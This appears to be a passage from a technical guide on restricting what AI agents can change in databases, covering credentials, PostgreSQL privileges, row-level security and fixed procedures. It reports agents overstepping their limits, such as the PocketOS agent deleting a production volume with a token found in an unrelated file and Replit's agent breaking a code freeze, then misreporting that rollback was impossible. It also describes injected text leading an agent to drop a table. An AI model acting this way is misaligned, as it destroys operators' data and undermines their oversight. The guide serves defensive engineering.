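# Limiting what AI agents can delete or change in a database: least privilege, data labels and restrictions on irreversible actions

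## How an agent comes to change a database, and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, with or without a person approving each call. A tool is a function that the surrounding software offers to the model. One tool might search a mailbox, and another might run a command in SQL, the language most business databases use for reading and changing records. With a database tool, an agent can look up an order, correct an address or delete old accounts in response to one English sentence. It can just as easily delete records that should be kept. Agents have wiped live data with no attacker involved, as happened at the software company PocketOS in 2026.

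Three kinds of control limit the damage an agent can do to a database. Permissions determine what a database account may do. Labels on tables, columns and rows state what kind of data they hold and which rules apply. Restrictions on irreversible actions hold back any operation the operator cannot undo. These controls act at different points between a person's request and the stored rows, and what each can achieve depends on how much of the request is still available at that point.

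### One request, followed to the database

A hypothetical subscription firm keeps its records in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. Its four tables hold 13,700,000 rows: 200,000 customers, 600,000 staff notes about them, 900,000 invoices and 12,000,000 web sessions (one row for each visit to the firm's site). An employee tells an agent to "clean up stale customer data". The employee means 9,000 sign-ups that people never confirmed.

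Foreign keys connect some of the tables. A foreign key ties a row to a row in another table and determines what happens when someone deletes that other row, as Aalto University's *constraints and integrity rules* explains. The firm's notes use ON DELETE CASCADE, so deleting a customer also deletes that customer's notes. The invoices use RESTRICT, which, according to Supabase's *Cascade Deletes*, aborts the deletion if any related row exists. A customer with an invoice therefore can't be deleted until the invoice is deleted. No foreign key links the web sessions to another table.

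The model receives the employee's sentence along with the operator's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any text the agent has already read. The sentence doesn't mention the 9,000 sign-ups. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with phone apps, which developers build for a fixed set of tasks and whose permissions they can choose in advance. An agent has only a task in natural language, often an underspecified one, and in effect writes its program as it goes.

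Once the model has settled on some reading of "stale", it emits a tool call, a structured message with the tool's name and its arguments. Here the tool runs SQL, and the argument is the SQL to run. The call goes to a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which programs offer tools to agents. The server takes a database address, a username and a password from its configuration, logs in once, and sends every later statement under that same account, according to *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which examined 254 public MCP servers for SQL databases. The username and password are the credential, which makes the database accept a request. Whoever set up the illustrative firm's server gave it the credential of the role, or database account, that owns all four tables.

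| Stage | What is present | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | The purpose: unconfirmed sign-ups | Often, the table names and foreign keys |
| Model | The sentence, the tool descriptions, text read so far | The employee's meaning of "stale" |
| Tool call | The tool's name and the SQL | The sentence, and the reasoning that led to the SQL |
| MCP server | The tool call and a credential | The purpose of the task |
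| Credential | An account name and proof that it is valid | Any reference to a task |
| Database | The account, its privileges, the SQL, the rows | The employee, the agent, the server's intended function |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that the person who asks, the model that chooses the action, the program that holds the credential and the service that carries out the request can all be different parties. It argues for checking authority at each tool call, because a broad credential issued at the start permits every later action alike. The path can also be longer than the one in the table, because an agent may hand parts of a task to sub-agents with their own instructions and credentials. The authority in use can then differ even more from what the employee delegated.

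### Six commands and the transaction

SELECT reads rows, INSERT adds them, UPDATE changes values in existing rows, and DELETE removes rows. UPDATE and DELETE normally include a WHERE condition that picks out the rows; without one, they apply to every row in the table. TRUNCATE empties whole tables at once. DROP TABLE removes the table itself, along with its indexes and rules.

On the illustrative database, a DELETE on the customers table with no condition would fail because some customers have invoices. A statement succeeds or fails as a whole, so every customer would stay. A plain TRUNCATE would fail too, but an agent looking for a way round the error would only need to add the word CASCADE. PostgreSQL's *TRUNCATE* warns that this option also empties every table with a foreign key to the one named, so the rule that protects invoices against DELETE would not protect them here. The command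 would remove all the customers, notes and invoices, a total of 1,700,000 illustrative rows. TRUNCATE also skips ON DELETE triggers, which are routines that run when a row is deleted, so a trigger that copies each deleted row into an archive would save nothing.

By contrast, DROP TABLE with CASCADE removes the table and the foreign-key rules that point to it but leaves the other tables in place, according to PostgreSQL's *DROP TABLE*. The firm would keep 1,500,000 notes and invoices (an illustrative figure) whose customer records no longer exist.

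PostgreSQL's *Privileges* lists separate privileges for SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE and TRUNCATE, but none for DROP. The right to alter or destroy a table comes with owning it, and nobody can grant or revoke that right on its own. Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of the manual for version 17, has the same rule. Owners can give up ordinary privileges such as DELETE, but they can grant them back at any time. Removing privileges from the owner's credential therefore won't make it safe for an agent, so the agent has to log in as another role. At the illustrative firm, the agent's reach (everything its credential can change or delete, whatever the task) is currently the table structure and all 13,700,000 rows, about 1,500 for each sign-up the employee had in mind.

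Some of these changes can be reversed for a short time. A transaction is a group of statements that takes effect completely or not at all. PostgreSQL's *Transactions* explains that BEGIN opens a transaction, COMMIT makes its changes permanent, and ROLLBACK cancels everything since BEGIN. ROLLBACK can also undo TRUNCATE and changes to a table's structure. A tutorial from Crunchy Data, a PostgreSQL company, demonstrates a structural change by adding address columns to a table and then rolling them back.

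By default, PostgreSQL runs a statement sent without BEGIN in its own transaction and commits it as soon as it succeeds. An agent that sends a lone DELETE through an SQL tool therefore learns how many rows it removed only after the removal is permanent, unless the server or its database library opened a transaction first. After the commit, ROLLBACK has no effect, and the firm needs a backup or some other copy to recover the rows.

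### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege should have kept the owner's credential away from a clean-up job. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among eight design principles for protecting stored data, on a page reproduced for a computer security course in *CSE 127* (Levchenko, 2017). Under this principle, programs and users "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The stated reason matters for agents because the principle primarily "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", and only secondarily the damage from deliberate misuse.

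Two other principles support least privilege. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults means that a system denies access unless a permission allows it, instead of allowing whatever isn't prohibited. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block a legitimate request, which a user soon complains about, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow something it shouldn't, which nobody may notice.

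Public MCP servers mostly don't follow the rule of least privilege. In 207 of the 254 repositories that Ma and colleagues studied, the setup instructions request more authority than the code appears to use. Forty-seven explicitly request root, superuser or all privileges, and 31 of those contain only SELECT and INSERT operations. The study compares the documentation with the source code, so it omits SQL that exists only at run time. The count of excessive requests could therefore be somewhat high, because a server with a general "run this SQL" tool may use more of its authority than its code shows. Such a server is still a concern, because the model decides how much of that authority to use.

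Least privilege is also hard to apply to agents because it assumes the job is known in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on one numbered issue in a software project. The task requires access only to one page and its comment box, but nobody can work that out until the task arrives. "Clean up stale customer data" is harder still, because even after the task arrives, the privileges it requires depend on what "stale" means.

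### The confused deputy, and three causes of damage

A program with valid authority can do harm when someone or something leads it to use that authority for the wrong purpose. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this failure. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler (a program that translates source code) had permission to write files in its home directory, where it recorded usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing file.

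Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence on its directory, with no way to specify which one it was using for which file. The code had been correct until somebody added the licence, so there was no faulty line to repair.

An MCP server similarly takes its instructions from the agent's side and its authority from the credential in its configuration. Ma and colleagues demonstrated the consequence with a server whose only function was reporting but whose credential had administrative rights. Hostile text in the agent's context led to a DROP TABLE command that deleted a table of user names and email addresses. The audit log accurately recorded an administrative operation by an authenticated account.

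Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, is only one way an agent can come to make an unwanted change to a database. The database itself can contain those instructions. If a staff member pastes a customer's email into a note, an agent that reads the note also reads whatever the customer wrote. Surapani and colleagues stress that a tool can be both the target of an agent's action and a source of untrusted text.

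An agent can wrongly change a database without any attacker when its SQL doesn't carry out its own plan. For example, it may plan to delete unconfirmed sign-ups but omit the WHERE condition, filter on the wrong column or connect to the live database instead of the test copy.

The third cause is an agent that does more than the requester meant, which researchers call overeager behaviour. The agent decides that "stale" covers anyone who has not logged in for a year, deletes those customers and their notes, and also clears out old web sessions. This plan goes beyond the mandate, meaning what the employee would recognise as having authorised. The SQL itself may be flawless, so a reviewer who looked only at the SQL could miss the error.

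The distinction matters because many defences address only one cause. A filter that detects planted instructions won't catch a missing WHERE clause, and a check for missing conditions won't catch a well-formed DELETE on the wrong customers. Training the model to be careful may help with all three causes, but Christodorescu and colleagues note that any such guarantee is statistical, since a model that correctly refuses 99 per cent of unauthorised requests still lets through the rest. A limit on the credential applies whatever the cause. For example, the database refuses a DROP from a role that does not own the table, whether the command came from an attacker, a mistake or an overzealous agent.

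### Where a check can stop the request

No single point on the path has all the information needed for a good decision. Ma and colleagues compared the usual places for a check when several servers share one credential. A check on the MCP call runs before the final SQL exists. A wrapper inside the server has the SQL, but a compromised server can bypass it. The database, or a proxy in front of it, can read the SQL and refuse it, but cannot tell which server sent it. Operating-system controls can identify the server process and cut off its connection, but they do not ordinarily distinguish a SELECT from a DROP.

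MAP checks database commands in the Linux kernel when a server process sends data to the database. It reads the first SQL keyword and compares it with the permission level set for that process. The lowest level permits SELECT, the middle one adds INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE, and the highest adds CREATE, DROP, ALTER and TRUNCATE. In tests on supported message formats, MAP blocked every operation above the process's permission level. It added an average delay of 28 microseconds per query and reduced median throughput by 13.6 per cent.

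This would help with part of the illustrative firm's problem. A clean-up job needs DELETE, so the server would get the middle ceiling, and MAP would block TRUNCATE and DROP but allow a DELETE of any size. Because MAP reads only the first keyword, it also counts a SELECT that calls a stored function as a read, even if the function deletes rows. Ma and colleagues leave finer decisions, such as which tables a statement may access, to the database's own rules.

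The three controls allow for those finer decisions, and each uses a different criterion. Permissions determine what an account may do. They can keep the agent away from invoices altogether, but an ordinary DELETE privilege on the customers table covers every customer in it. Labels identify the kind of data. If a role can delete both web sessions and customers, labels can mark the sessions as disposable and the customers as personal records with a retention rule. (Information-flow labels, a related technique, track where a piece of text came from.) Restrictions on irreversible actions depend on whether the operator can undo the change. A DELETE on a disposable copy is harmless, but the same command is serious once it has been committed on the live table.

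If nobody can undo an operation, it can wait at an approval gate until a person or a separate program allows it. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for something similar, a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which makes room for human judgment about whether the access is necessary. A person approving the operation still needs a criterion to judge it by. For any of the controls to single out the 9,000 sign-ups in the example, somebody has to define "stale" as a condition on rows that a program can check, such as an empty confirmation date.

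## Finding every credential the agent can use

At the illustrative firm, the agent is meant to use the owner role's password, but it may also have access to other credentials. A coding agent usually runs commands on a developer's computer under the developer's user account, so it can read nearly every file the developer can, including any that contain saved passwords. Restricting the intended credential doesn't restrict the others, so the first step is to list everything the agent could log in with, whether or not anyone gave it to the agent.

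### Where credentials turn up

Many credentials are stored in files, such as the MCP server's configuration. A deployment script may also contain an access token, a long string that a service accepts in place of a username and password. Command-line tools save their own logins. Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* notes that logging in to its command-line tool through the browser creates a token with the account's full access. Such a token works on every project the account belongs to, including projects created later.

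Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to any program it starts, so an agent launched from a developer's terminal inherits the terminal's variables. Developers use them to keep passwords out of source code, so a hosting platform's store of variables contains working credentials. In October 2026 an attacker broke into Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, and decrypted some customers' variables. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) states that the theft affected at most 1.85 per cent of workspaces, or about 100,000. *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026) warned that variables can include database credentials, so Railway advised all its customers to replace every one. An agent that can read a project's variables can use every password among them without breaking in.

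A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. Several programs often share one, so it has every privilege that any of them needs. If the illustrative firm's billing job and its agent log in under one account, the agent can change invoices because the billing job needs to. Shared credentials are also easy to lose track of. A Railway workspace token lets a team's automated jobs act on a whole workspace, which is a group of projects. Until November 2026, only the person who created such a token could see or revoke it, according to Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026). Railway's setting for hiding projects from some staff doesn't change what workspace tokens can reach.

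Tokens for the hosting platform can do more damage than most database passwords. PostgreSQL stores its tables as files on a disk, or volume, that the platform supplies. SQL privileges apply only to commands sent to PostgreSQL, so they can't block a request to the platform to delete the volume. The illustrative firm could limit its agent's role to SELECT on a single table and still lose all 13,700,000 illustrative rows to one request made with a hosting token. Some of these tokens can also be used to get into the database itself. Railway's *Public API* includes operations for resetting database passwords, and at Supabase the permission to change a database's configuration also covers its password.

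### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live production database those firms depended on. It used a hosting token that PocketOS had stored for another purpose. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

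The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes before release, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume. It then searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of the company's services.

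The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the platform. The request called the volumeDelete operation with the volume's identifier. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. By Crane's count, this took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. A model writes such an explanation after the event, so it is weaker evidence than the request itself. Anthropic says that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is less likely to escape sandboxes (closed-off test environments) in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

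The backups seemed to have been deleted with the database, so PocketOS restored the newest copy Crane could recover, which was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it on Sunday, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

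### The founder's account and Railway's

Railway's version comes from Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and from the statement Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, gave to Leib.

| Point | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Railway gave no warning that a token made for domains could delete volumes | Narrower tokens existed, but the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious |
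| The deletion | One request destroyed production data with no confirmation | The API treated the request like any other with a valid token, on an old route that lacked the dashboard's delay |
| The backups | They were in the same volume and went with it | They looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster backups off-site |
| The recovery | No answer after 30 hours | Data restored 30 minutes after Cooper and Crane made contact |

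The two recovery times are compatible, because Cooper measured his from when the two men connected, and Crane later confirmed it. The disagreement about the token is more instructive. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access. An account token gives access to everything in every workspace the user belongs to, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token can be limited to one environment in one project. The fourth is OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application chosen permissions on a consent page. The token in Crane's file was an account token, the broadest of the four.

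A project token for staging would have prevented the deletion, because Railway accepts a project token only for requests to the environment it was created for. But Crane had needed a token for managing domains, and if those domains belonged to live services, even a project token would have needed access to production. Railway's documentation distinguishes its three dashboard tokens by where they apply, and describes no way to let a token change domains but not delete volumes. Railway did have scoped tokens, contrary to what Crane said, but Crane was right that none of the dashboard tokens fitted the job. On Railway's forum, the user mariocodesforfun had asked about read-only access and learned that tokens inherit the user's own permissions. Another user wanted a read-only token for work with AI agents.

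Users who deleted a volume through the dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API, including the agent's, took effect at once. Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API, as its *Changelog #0288* describes. Railway also began to delay the deletion of backups and promised to rework how users choose a token's scope. In November it let workspace administrators see every workspace token, with its creator and date, and revoke any of them.

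The 48-hour delay makes a deletion like this one recoverable, but an agent with a stray account token can still request it. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own MCP server, which leaves no token on disk, limits the agent to the projects a user selects and offers a fixed set of tools. He claims that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that would be true only if the agent had no other route to the platform. The agent at PocketOS wrote its own request on the command line, and installing an MCP server would not have removed the old token from the file.

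### A code freeze at Replit

PocketOS had written safety rules into its project configuration, and the agent quoted one of them to Crane after breaking it. An earlier case shows even more clearly that an instruction does little to prevent an action the agent's credential still allows.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a business community for software founders, was trying out the AI agent on Replit, a platform where people build applications by describing them. He had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent any change to the live system, but the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters. The warnings were text for the model to read and did not change what the agent's database access permitted, so the database carried out the agent's commands.

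TechTarget reports that the agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that nobody could roll the database back to an earlier version. After a deletion, the operator should check the recovery options directly, because the agent may be wrong about them.

According to SaaStr, the biggest problem was that the application's preview and live versions shared a database. Any experiment on the preview could therefore change real records. On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate development from production automatically. The first version of this separation gave each application a development database by default, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* adds that Replit planned to extend it to all users within weeks, without them having to do anything.

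Replit's agent now reads production data through a read replica, a read-only copy that is continually updated. A DELETE sent to the replica fails no matter how the model has interpreted its instructions, which is what Lemkin had wanted from the freeze.

### Listing the credentials

An operator can build the list by searching the machine where the agent runs and checking each provider's page of issued tokens. On the machine, a person or an ordinary script, working under the same user account as the agent, looks through configuration files, scripts, environment variables and saved logins. The providers' pages may show tokens whose files everybody has forgotten. The list should record where each credential is, who issued it and what it was for. It should leave out the secret itself so that an agent can't take a password from the list.

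Old tokens deserve particular attention. Until August 2026, a Supabase personal token had the same access as its owner's account. Supabase (2026) then began to introduce narrower tokens, but these did not at first work with its MCP server, so anyone who needed the server had to create a token with account-wide access. In October, Supabase made the narrower tokens available to everyone and added support for them to the MCP server. A firm that connected an agent before then may well still have a broader token saved somewhere.

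An agent can use some credentials that it can't read. A Railway administrator can mark an environment as restricted, which stops ordinary members from viewing its variables, but those members can still trigger a deployment by pushing code to the project's repository. An agent with the same rights could push code that deletes customer records, and the live application would run it with the production password. The right to deploy to production therefore belongs on the list.

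### Testing what each one can do

A credential's name and original purpose don't reliably indicate what it can do, as the PocketOS token showed. Railway's engineers found the same during the October attack. The attacker had stolen a credential meant only for building customers' applications, but an internal scheduling system also accepted it as a trusted client's. Cooper and colleagues explain that the attacker used that system to read the histories of other builds, including some of their variables.

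Supabase's guide suggests a harmless test. The operator creates a token that can only read one project's settings and makes two requests with it. The first, for the project's details, succeeds. The second, for a description of the database's structure, needs another permission, so the service refuses it with error code 403. To find out whether a token can delete things, the operator should create a disposable project or volume within the token's reach and try to delete it with the token.

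The script that runs these tests has to detect refusals. Railway's API returns HTTP status code 200, which normally means success, even when it denies a request, and puts the refusal in a list of errors inside the reply. A script that checked only the status code would record a denied deletion as successful.

For the illustrative firm, the finished list might look like this:

| Credential | Where it is | What tests show it can do | What the firm does |
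|---|---|---|---|
| Password of the owner role | MCP server's configuration | Change or delete all 13,700,000 illustrative rows | Replaces it with a narrower role |
| Hosting account token | An old script for domain settings | Delete the volume beneath any database | Revokes it |
| Billing job's password | Environment variable | Change 900,000 illustrative invoices | Removes it from the agent's environment |
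| Staging password | Project settings file | Change the staging copy only | Keeps it |

### Removing and narrowing

Revoking a credential at the provider is safer than deleting the file that contains it, because copies may exist elsewhere. If another program still needs the credential, as the billing job does, the agent should run under a different user account or on a different machine, so that it cannot read the credential. An agent that needs access should get a separate credential, which the operator can narrow or revoke without breaking anything else.

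Hosting platforms differ in how far an operator can narrow a token's permissions. DigitalOcean, another hosting company, has a separate permission for deletion. DigitalOcean's *database:delete* describes a scope that covers only deleting managed databases. A token with that scope must also carry four read scopes, such as the one for viewing databases. An operator can therefore let an agent view databases without letting it delete them. Before April 2024, a token gave either read access or full access to all of a team's resources, according to DigitalOcean (2024).

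Supabase has many permissions, but some cover several operations. Write access to "Project settings" allows its holder to restart, pause, update or delete a project, so an agent given this access so that it can restart a project can also delete it. Supabase warns that its MCP server can reach all projects if the server's address does not name one.

Even a well-chosen token scope limits only requests to the platform. According to Supabase's guide, the token's permissions don't apply to commands that connect with the database password. Leaving out a scope like database:delete prevents the token from being used to delete the whole database, but the role's SQL privileges determine whether a DELETE sent over an ordinary database connection succeeds.

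### Separating staging from production

Separate environments protect production only if each has its own credentials and rejects the other's. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the account token in the unrelated file worked in both. In July 2026, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a production database for a test one, according to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). Backups recovered only part of the data.

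A model that has confused two environments may write a correct command for the wrong one. If the agent has only a staging credential, the command fails in production and the only result is an error message. The operator can confirm this in advance by trying the staging credential against production. An agent that needs live data to investigate a fault can use a read-only replica, as at Replit, and keep its write access in staging.

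### Replacing long-lived tokens

The PocketOS token still worked long after Crane created it because it had no expiration date. Under OAuth, Railway issues access tokens that last one hour, so one left in a file is soon useless. An application can also request a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens without another login. The refresh token belongs on the list too, since anyone who has it can keep renewing access until the user revokes it.

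Database logins can also be temporary. In May 2026 Supabase introduced an experimental way to connect with a temporary token instead of the database password (*Feature Preview*, 2026). An administrator chooses the role each user connects with, and the user never learns the password. An agent could get access this way for the length of a task and leave no usable credential for the next agent to find.

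Token expiry does not limit what an agent can do while the token is valid. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a one-hour token with the same scope would also have allowed it.

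## Granting only the database permissions the job needs

An agent's database role determines what it can change, whatever kind of credential it logs in with. At the example firm, that role currently owns all four tables, but the clean-up job only requires the agent to find unconfirmed sign-ups in the customers table and delete them. The agent doesn't need to change any values, read invoices or access web sessions.

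### A role for the clean-up job

At first, PostgreSQL lets only a table's owner or a superuser (an account exempt from permission checks) do anything with the table. Everyone else needs a grant. The firm can therefore create a separate account for the agent and add only what the job requires:

```sql
CREATE ROLE cleanup_agent LOGIN;

GRANT SELECT (id, confirmed_at, last_login)
  ON customers TO cleanup_agent;
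GRANT DELETE ON customers TO cleanup_agent;
```

The first grant lets the agent read three columns, which it needs because a DELETE with a WHERE condition has to read the columns in the condition. A query for customers' email addresses fails, and so does any command on the notes, invoices or sessions. DELETE permission can't be limited to particular columns, since the command removes whole rows. The role has no TRUNCATE privilege, and because it owns nothing, it can't drop or alter a table.

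The agent's role could still gain permissions without any change to its own grants. A privilege granted to PUBLIC applies to every role, including the agent's. In PostgreSQL, members of a role that owns tables can also inherit the right to alter or drop them, so the firm must not make the agent's role a member of the owning role.

In the example, 120,000 customers have invoices, and the agent can't delete these customers because it can no longer delete their invoices first. It can still delete the other 80,000. A DELETE that includes even one customer with an invoice fails as a whole, but the agent can retry in smaller batches until it has removed all 80,000.

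### A rule for individual rows

A grant of DELETE doesn't distinguish one customer from another. Row-level security does, by adding a condition that the database tests on each row. As PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains, this test normally comes before any condition in the user's own query, so an agent can't get round it by leaving out the WHERE clause. Each rule, or policy, can apply to a single command and a single role, according to PostgreSQL's *CREATE POLICY*. Suppose the firm decides that its agent may delete only customers who have not logged in for 24 months:

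```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY agent_reads ON customers
  FOR SELECT TO cleanup_agent
  USING (true);

CREATE POLICY agent_deletes ON customers
  FOR DELETE TO cleanup_agent
  USING (last_login IS NULL
      OR last_login < now() - interval '24 months');
```

The test for NULL, an empty value, is easy to forget. People who never confirmed their sign-up have never logged in, so their last_login is empty. Comparing an empty value with a date gives neither true nor false, and PostgreSQL skips any row where the condition isn't true. Without this test, the rule would prevent the deletion of the 9,000 sign-ups the employee wants to remove.

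| What the agent logs in with | Customers it can delete (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| The owner's credential | 200,000 |
| Its own role, with DELETE on customers | 80,000 |
| The same role, with the 24-month rule | 60,000 |
| *Sign-ups the employee meant* | *9,000* |

The agent can still delete more than six customers for each one the employee had in mind. The firm could prevent this by testing for an empty confirmation date instead. But the same role is used for every clean-up job, and next month's may involve customers who confirmed and later left. Unless permissions are set separately for each task, a role has to cover every job it is used for. The 60,000 may also include customers whose records the firm must keep for a court case, and the firm can't identify them from a login date.

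Turning on row-level security can affect the rest of the system, because a role that is subject to it and has no applicable policy sees no rows. If the firm's website logs in under an ordinary role, it will no longer find any customers. A developer might fix this with a policy that lets every role do everything, but PostgreSQL combines ordinary policies with OR, so the new policy would also restore the agent's access to all 80,000 customers. A policy that names only the website's role avoids this. The firm can also declare the agent's limit as a restrictive policy, which PostgreSQL combines with the others using AND, so other policies cannot loosen it.

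Even PostgreSQL's maintainers have got such a rule wrong. An example in the manual tested the new version of a row but not the existing one. According to the correction notice, *pgsql: Doc: fix oversimplified example for CREATE POLICY*, the example would have let users delete other users' rows, contrary to the accompanying text. The firm should therefore test its rule by logging in as the agent and trying to delete the record of a customer who logged in yesterday.

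Row-level security filters rows silently, so that test should not look for an error message. If a policy hides every row that a delete command targets, the database returns a count of 0 deleted rows. An agent that tries to delete 500 customer records but deletes only 300 gets no explanation, and might report that the job is complete. In PostgreSQL, an operator can turn off the row_security setting to get an error whenever a policy would filter a query's results. Turning it off doesn't bypass the policies.

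### What SQL permissions let through

So far the agent's role has no UPDATE privilege, and it should stay that way. An UPDATE that sets every email address to an empty string would destroy 200,000 addresses without changing the number of rows, so a monitor that counts rows would not detect the loss. Granting UPDATE only on specific columns reduces the exposure. In the manual's example, which imitates a file of user accounts, Alice can change her real name but not her user name, and a further check limits her login program to five options. She can still enter the wrong real name.

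UPDATE permission can also let an agent get around the rule on deletions, because the policy checks the values in the row when the DELETE runs. If the agent could update last_login, it could clear the date for any customer and then delete that customer, so all 80,000 would again be at risk. A rule like this works only if the agent cannot write to the columns the rule checks.

The agent has no privileges on the staff notes, but deleting a customer also deletes that customer's notes. Lane (2009) explained in *Re: bug?*, a post to the project's mailing list, that PostgreSQL runs the queries behind a foreign key with the permissions of the other table's owner. A developer confirmed in *How should RLS treat ON DELETE CASCADE, ON UPDATE CASCADE* that row-level rules don't stop this either, so users can delete rows they can't see. At the average of three notes per customer, deleting the 60,000 customers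 would also delete an illustrative 180,000 notes.

An administrator could easily miss this. When another user worked out the behaviour by experiment, Albe (2020) replied in *Re: No docs for interaction of ON DELETE/UPDATE and permissions* that he knew of no documentation for it outside the source code. The same mechanism protects the invoices, since the database can check for them even when the role isn't allowed to read them. If the notes matter, the firm can change their foreign key from CASCADE to RESTRICT, so that the agent can't delete a customer who has notes.

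Superusers and roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute always skip row rules, and table owners normally do. Owners can make the rules apply to them with FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY, but an agent with the owner's credential could still turn row security off, a privilege that belongs only to the table owner. Hosted services also provide exempt credentials for convenience. Ma and colleagues note that public MCP servers often recommend Supabase's service-role key, which bypasses every row-level rule in a project.

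TRUNCATE also ignores row rules, because it acts on the whole table. Crunchy Data's *Row Security Policies*, a copy of the manual for version 17, lists it among the operations "not subject to row security". Granting the agent TRUNCATE as a faster kind of DELETE would let it bypass the 24-month rule.

Functions are harder to check because their effects don't appear in the role's grants. PostgreSQL functions normally run with the caller's permissions, but one marked SECURITY DEFINER runs with its owner's. An old maintenance function with this mark could therefore empty a table for any role allowed to call it, and by default every role may call a new function. The firm should list the functions marked this way and revoke the agent's access to any it doesn't need. CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* (2019) describes an attack on those that refer to a table or another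 function without naming its schema. An attacker may be able to create an object with the same name that PostgreSQL finds first, and the function then uses that object with its owner's permissions.

### Fixed procedures in place of free SQL

This feature of the functions is dangerous but also useful, because it lets an agent without any DELETE privilege delete a customer by calling a function that checks the customer first. David Clark and David Wilson set out the general idea in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military security was mainly about keeping information secret, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error in their records. Businesses had long guarded against both by letting staff change records only in set ways. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a clerk records every transaction in two places,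 so the books don't balance if one entry is missing.

Clark and Wilson called such a change a well-formed transaction. In their model, only approved procedures may alter protected data, and the system keeps a list of which users may run which procedures on which data. User input counts as unchecked until a procedure validates or rejects it. A separate test confirms that the data are in a valid state. The computer can enforce the list, but a person has to certify that each procedure is correct, and whoever certifies a procedure may not run it.

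This fits an agent well. The model's arguments are unchecked input, and the agent should be able to run procedures but not write or approve them. For the clean-up job, the firm might create one procedure:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION delete_unconfirmed(target bigint)
RETURNS void
LANGUAGE sql
SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = pg_catalog, pg_temp
AS $$
  DELETE FROM public.customers
  WHERE id = target AND confirmed_at IS NULL;
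$$;

REVOKE ALL ON FUNCTION delete_unconfirmed(bigint) FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION delete_unconfirmed(bigint)
  TO cleanup_agent;
REVOKE DELETE ON customers FROM cleanup_agent;
```

The agent can now delete only the 9,000 illustrative sign-ups and any notes attached to them. It cannot delete a customer who confirmed, however broadly it interprets "stale". The search_path line guards against the attack that CYBERTEC describes. If the table's owner also owns the function, the row-level rule no longer applies to these deletions, so only the condition inside the function limits them. The last line is just as important, because an agent that keeps its DELETE privilege can delete rows without calling the function.

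An MCP server can offer the same fixed operation as a tool and still hold the owner's password. A flaw in the server's code then exposes all 13,700,000 rows in the example, even though the list of tools looks safe. The restriction is much stronger when the server's role can only run the procedure.

Fixed procedures make the agent less flexible, because somebody has to foresee each kind of change, then write, review and test the code for it. If a manager asks the agent to merge duplicate customers and no procedure exists for that, the agent can't do it, even when the SQL would be simple. A firm with many small, varied tasks may end up with dozens of procedures and be tempted to write one that updates any column of any row, which is in effect a general SQL tool. Faulty code in a procedure also runs with the procedure owner's rights every time the agent calls it.

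A general SQL tool suits exploratory work, where nobody can list the questions in advance. Most of that work is reading, so the firm can let the agent write its own SQL through a role that has only SELECT privileges, and make changes through a second connection whose role can only run procedures. If the changes are too varied to write procedures for, the next best choice is a narrow role with row-level rules.

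### When several servers share one account

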